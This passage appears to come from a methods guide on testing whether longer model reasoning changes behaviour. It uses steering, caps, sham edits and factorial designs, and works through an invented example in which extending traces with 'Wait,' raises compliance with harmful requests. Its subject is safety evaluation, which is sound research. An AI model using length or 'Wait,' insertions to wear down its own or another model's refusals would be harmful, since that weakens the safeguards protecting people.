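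Filler may also have effects of its own. The rows of dots that Lanham's group used did not improve accuracy, but *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) cites earlier work in which meaningless tokens helped specially trained models with algorithmic tasks. Readable filler can change the reasoning that follows it, as the Wikipedia paragraphs did in the study of seven edits. Two traces that are equally long just after the insertion may therefore end up with very different lengths, so the experimenter needs to compare their final lengths too.

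A control can also stop being neutral when the intervention gets stronger. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) shortened the reasoning of Qwen3 models by adding a vector to their internal activations at paragraph breaks to steer them away from expressing doubt. The control was a random vector of the same size. In a test at single paragraph breaks, the next paragraph began with doubt 96.5% of the time with no vector, 94.1% with the random vector and 74.2% with the steering vector.

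Vitenko kept the strength low in this test because at higher strengths even the control edits suppressed doubt, so the test could no longer show that the effect came from the meaning of the edit. The paper gives no figures for those strengths. In whole solutions, full-strength random vectors left doubt close to its usual level, so the problem may be limited to certain controls or settings. A refusal experiment would benefit from comparing the filler with untouched traces at every length, since 2,000 tokens of it may not be as harmless as 200.

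### Natural traces grouped by length

Comparing longer and shorter natural traces for the same request avoids both foreign text and cuts, but whatever made one trace longer may also have changed the answer.

This control is most useful alongside an intervention that assigns lengths at random. Natural traces have no editing artifacts, but the model chooses their length, which can distort the comparison. Random assignment removes that problem but can introduce editing artifacts. If both methods show the same effect, it is less likely to be an artifact of either, although both could still be wrong in the same direction. Natural traces also cover a limited range of lengths. If a model always refuses a request within 300 tokens, they don't show what it would do after 2,000.

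### Several ways to reach the same length

If length itself causes the effect, different ways of changing it should give similar results at the same length. Besides caps and added words, Liu and colleagues list reinforcement learning with length constraints and training on compressed traces. But training changes the model's weights, so it could alter refusals directly.

Vitenko used two methods to shorten a small model's output by nearly the same amount on 400 mathematics problems. Half-strength steering saved 29.8% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, while banning words such as "Wait" and "However" saved 30.5% and lowered accuracy by 5.1 points. The loss in accuracy therefore depended on the method of shortening, not only on the amount.

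In another of Vitenko's tests, every condition started from the same partial trace, at the point where the model's answer had settled, so differences in the earlier text can't explain the results. Closing the reasoning there lowered accuracy by 3.9 points compared with letting the model continue normally. Steering shortened the remaining reasoning by 75% but changed accuracy by only −0.3 points (95% interval −3.2 to 2.7).

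Agreement between procedures is less convincing when they share an artifact. For example, two kinds of cap that both end with "Final Answer:" could agree because of that cue.

### A fixed analysis plan

Before the main runs, experimenters can also write down which lengths they will compare, how they will measure the outcome, which runs they will exclude and what result would count against their hypothesis. Without such a plan, they can try several analyses and report the most striking one. Three ways of measuring length, two graders and two exclusion rules give 12 possible analyses, and trying them all raises the risk of a false positive, just as testing many lengths does.

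Preregistering a comparison doesn't correct a biased procedure. If the answer cue lowers refusals at short caps, it will still do so in a preregistered experiment.

### A study that combined several controls

Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) used most of these controls in *Entertain, then Cancel*, a study of how models understand "some" and "or". The study isn't about safety, but it also tests whether a model's answer changes when it reasons for longer.

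Someone who hears "some students passed" usually infers that not all of them did. This is the pragmatic reading. On the literal reading, they may all have passed. The researchers measured how often models chose the pragmatic reading, and they varied the reasoning in several ways:

- They capped it at budgets from 64 to 2,048 tokens. They then added either a stock phrase about limited time or only the end marker, to check whether the phrase mattered.
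- They cut natural traces at successive points and asked for an answer at each one.
- They planned to group eight natural traces per item by length and to force some traces beyond their natural end.
- They plotted the results against realized length as well as the assigned budget.
- They switched reasoning on and off, but treated this as a change of mode, because the switch also changes the text around the prompt.

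The table shows how the share of pragmatic readings changed in Qwen3-8B compared with no reasoning:

| Reasoning | "Some" | "Or" |
|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens, time phrase | +37.2 points | +4.0 |
| 512 tokens, time phrase | +5.1 | −15.2 |
| 1,024 tokens, time phrase | −21.8 | −31.3 |
| 1,024 tokens, end marker only | −24.4 | −34.3 |
| Natural end | −28.2 | −36.4 |

An experimenter who compared no reasoning with 128 tokens of reasoning would conclude that reasoning makes the model more pragmatic, but one who compared no reasoning with reasoning that ran to its natural end would conclude the opposite. A refusal experiment that tests only two lengths could miss a similar reversal.

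The time phrase made little difference at 1,024 tokens, but the table has no comparison without the phrase at 128 tokens, where the large rise for "some" appears. When Kou and colleagues cut natural traces at 128 tokens and added only the end marker, pragmatic readings of "some" rose by 16.2 points, from 35.8% to 52.0%, then fell to 1.1% by the end of the trace. A summary table elsewhere in the paper gives the rise as 23.1 points. The model isn't given its cap in advance, so its first 128 tokens should be similar in both procedures. The gap between 37.2 and 16.2 points probably comes from the phrase, from chance, or from the items, since the caps used only 26 to 33 items per word and the cuts used 300.

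The nearest thing to a sham edit was a cut at zero tokens, which produced 35.8% pragmatic readings, close to the 38.8% with reasoning switched off. This is a useful check on the software, but it can't show how a model reacts to an interruption because there is no reasoning to interrupt. Cuts led to invalid answers in other models. For Qwen3.5-9B, the researchers excluded 1,163 of 1,800 "some" traces because the model gave an invalid answer at one or more of the cuts.

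They also report that 67.4% of Qwen3-8B's "some" traces gave a pragmatic answer at an early cut and a literal one at the end. A trace meets the first condition if it gave a pragmatic answer at any of up to eight cuts. If each of eight cuts had an independent 13% chance of giving a pragmatic answer, 67% of traces would have at least one. The rise and fall in the average is therefore better evidence that the reading changes during the trace.

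### Control sentences of equal length

In another part of the study, the researchers opened each trace with a sentence about what the speaker intends. They compared it with a neutral sentence about careful reasoning and a sentence about strict logic. In a first run the neutral sentence had only 16 tokens, so they reported that run separately and later used 26 tokens for all three. The table shows the share of pragmatic readings of "some":

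| Opening sentence | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 15.4% | 1.3% |
| Neutral | 2.6% | 10.3% | 11.5% |
| Logic | 9.0% | 9.0% | 5.1% |
| Speaker's intention | 12.8% | 29.5% | 44.9% |

In Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-9B, the sentence about intention had a much larger effect than either control, so the 26 extra tokens can't explain it. In Qwen3-8B, its effect was only 3.8 points larger than the logic sentence's, which could be chance, since results varied by 6 to 8 points between runs. The neutral sentence raised the share in Qwen3.5-9B by about 10 points. Without that control, the researchers would have credited those points to the content about intention.

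### Changes of mode and departures from the plan

Across 40 open models, 30 read "some" or "or" more literally with full reasoning than with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, and four moved the other way. If reasoning had no effect, chance would produce a significant literal shift in about two of the 40. But this comparison changes the reasoning mode, so it shows that reasoning matters without showing whether its length does. Kou and colleagues base their claims about length on the budgets. The same caution applies to the sharp fall in attack success when Chen, Zhang and colleagues switched a model's reasoning off.

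The format of the question also mattered. Reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of pragmatic readings of "some" by 21.2 points on yes-or-no questions, but lowered it by 5.1 points when the model had three options. By removing the speaker's sentence and by rewording the question so that "No" was the pragmatic answer, the researchers found that much of the rise was a general shift toward answering "Yes".

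The researchers had registered their predictions and tests before the main runs, and they list what happened to each:

- They planned a regression with random effects, which give each item its own baseline, but had no software for it. They used an ordinary regression with clustered errors.
- A combined score over several kinds of item rose by 0.5 points in Qwen3-14B, where they had predicted a fall. They call the prediction partly supported, because the results for "some" and "or" did fall.
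- They did not run the tests for two predictions.
- Four registered methods for restoring the pragmatic reading failed. The method they recommend, which uses the answer after 128 tokens, came from later exploration, and they tested it once on new items.
- They required an automated grader to reach a kappa of 0.70 with human labels. It reached 0.33, so their main results use only multiple-choice answers.

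The change from random effects to clustered errors matters because the analysis used realized length. Clustered errors change the estimated uncertainty but not the estimate, so items that naturally get longer reasoning can still bias the estimate. Random effects would have corrected for some of this bias. The results section also gives no separate figures for the forced extensions or for the natural traces grouped by length, although the plan required the effect to have the same direction in the length groups.

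The rule about the grader would suit refusal experiments well, because an experimenter who sets the required level of agreement in advance can't relax it after seeing that the grader gives the expected result.

### From a raw difference to a conclusion

Suppose an experimenter gives a model the same harmful requests in three conditions. All the figures are invented.

| Condition | What happens at the natural end of the trace | Measured compliance | After grader correction |
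|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | The model answers | 20% | 20% |
| Sham edit | The experimenter adds "Wait," and closes the reasoning | 25% | 25% |
| Extended | The experimenter adds "Wait," and closes the reasoning after 1,000 more tokens | 32% | 28% |

The raw difference between untouched and extended traces is 12 percentage points. The sham edit accounts for 5 of them, which leaves 7.

People then label a random sample of answers from each condition. In the sample, the grader makes no mistakes in the untouched and sham conditions, but it labels 5.6% of the refusals after extended traces as compliance. The corrected rate for extended traces is $(0.32 - 0.056)/(1 - 0.056) = 28\%$. The correction removes another 4 points and leaves 3.

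The rollouts give this remainder a standard error of 2.0 points, clustered by prompt. The grader's error rate comes from about 140 hand-labelled refusals, which adds 1.5 points of uncertainty. The total standard error is $\sqrt{2.0^2 + 1.5^2} = 2.5$, and the 95% interval is

$$3 \pm 1.96 \times 2.5 = -1.9 \text{ to } 7.9 \text{ points}.$$

The experiment therefore hasn't shown that longer reasoning raises compliance, but an increase of nearly 8 points from a starting rate of 20% also fits the data, so length can't be called harmless either. Detecting a true effect of 3 points 80% of the time would require a standard error of about 1.1 and roughly five and a half times as many prompts and hand labels.

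The procedure as a whole still raised true compliance from 20% to 28%. That rise matters to anyone who plans to use "Wait," to make a deployed model reason for longer, regardless of whether the extra tokens or the word itself caused it.

### Checking whether the artifacts add up

Subtracting the sham effect assumes that "Wait," has the same influence in a long trace as in a short one, but its influence might fade over 1,000 tokens of further reasoning. If it contributes only 1 point by the time the model answers, the effect of length is 7 points rather than 3.

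A factorial design tests this by combining every level of one factor with every level of the other. Here it needs a fourth condition, in which the experimenter blocks the end marker and lets the model write 1,000 more tokens without adding "Wait,". Suppose compliance in that condition is 27% after grader correction:

| | No extra reasoning | 1,000 extra tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Without "Wait," | 20% | 27% |
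| With "Wait," | 25% | 28% |

If the effects added up, the new condition would show 23%, because length would add 3 points with or without the word. Instead, length adds 7 points without "Wait," and 3 with it. The difference between these two effects, −4 points, is the interaction. If it is real, length has no single effect, and the experimenter should report both values.

Interactions are hard to measure because they combine the random error of four conditions. In this example, the interaction's standard error is about 2.8 points from the rollouts alone, so the experiment would reliably detect only interactions of about 8 points or more. A result of −4 could easily be chance, and a non-significant interaction is weak evidence that the artifacts are additive. If they are, averaging the two length effects lowers the standard error from 2.0 to 1.4 points, not counting grader uncertainty.

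The fourth condition has artifacts too, because blocking the end marker disturbs the model. Grader errors shrink or enlarge differences as well as shifting them, so the experimenter has to correct all four compliance rates before calculating the interaction.
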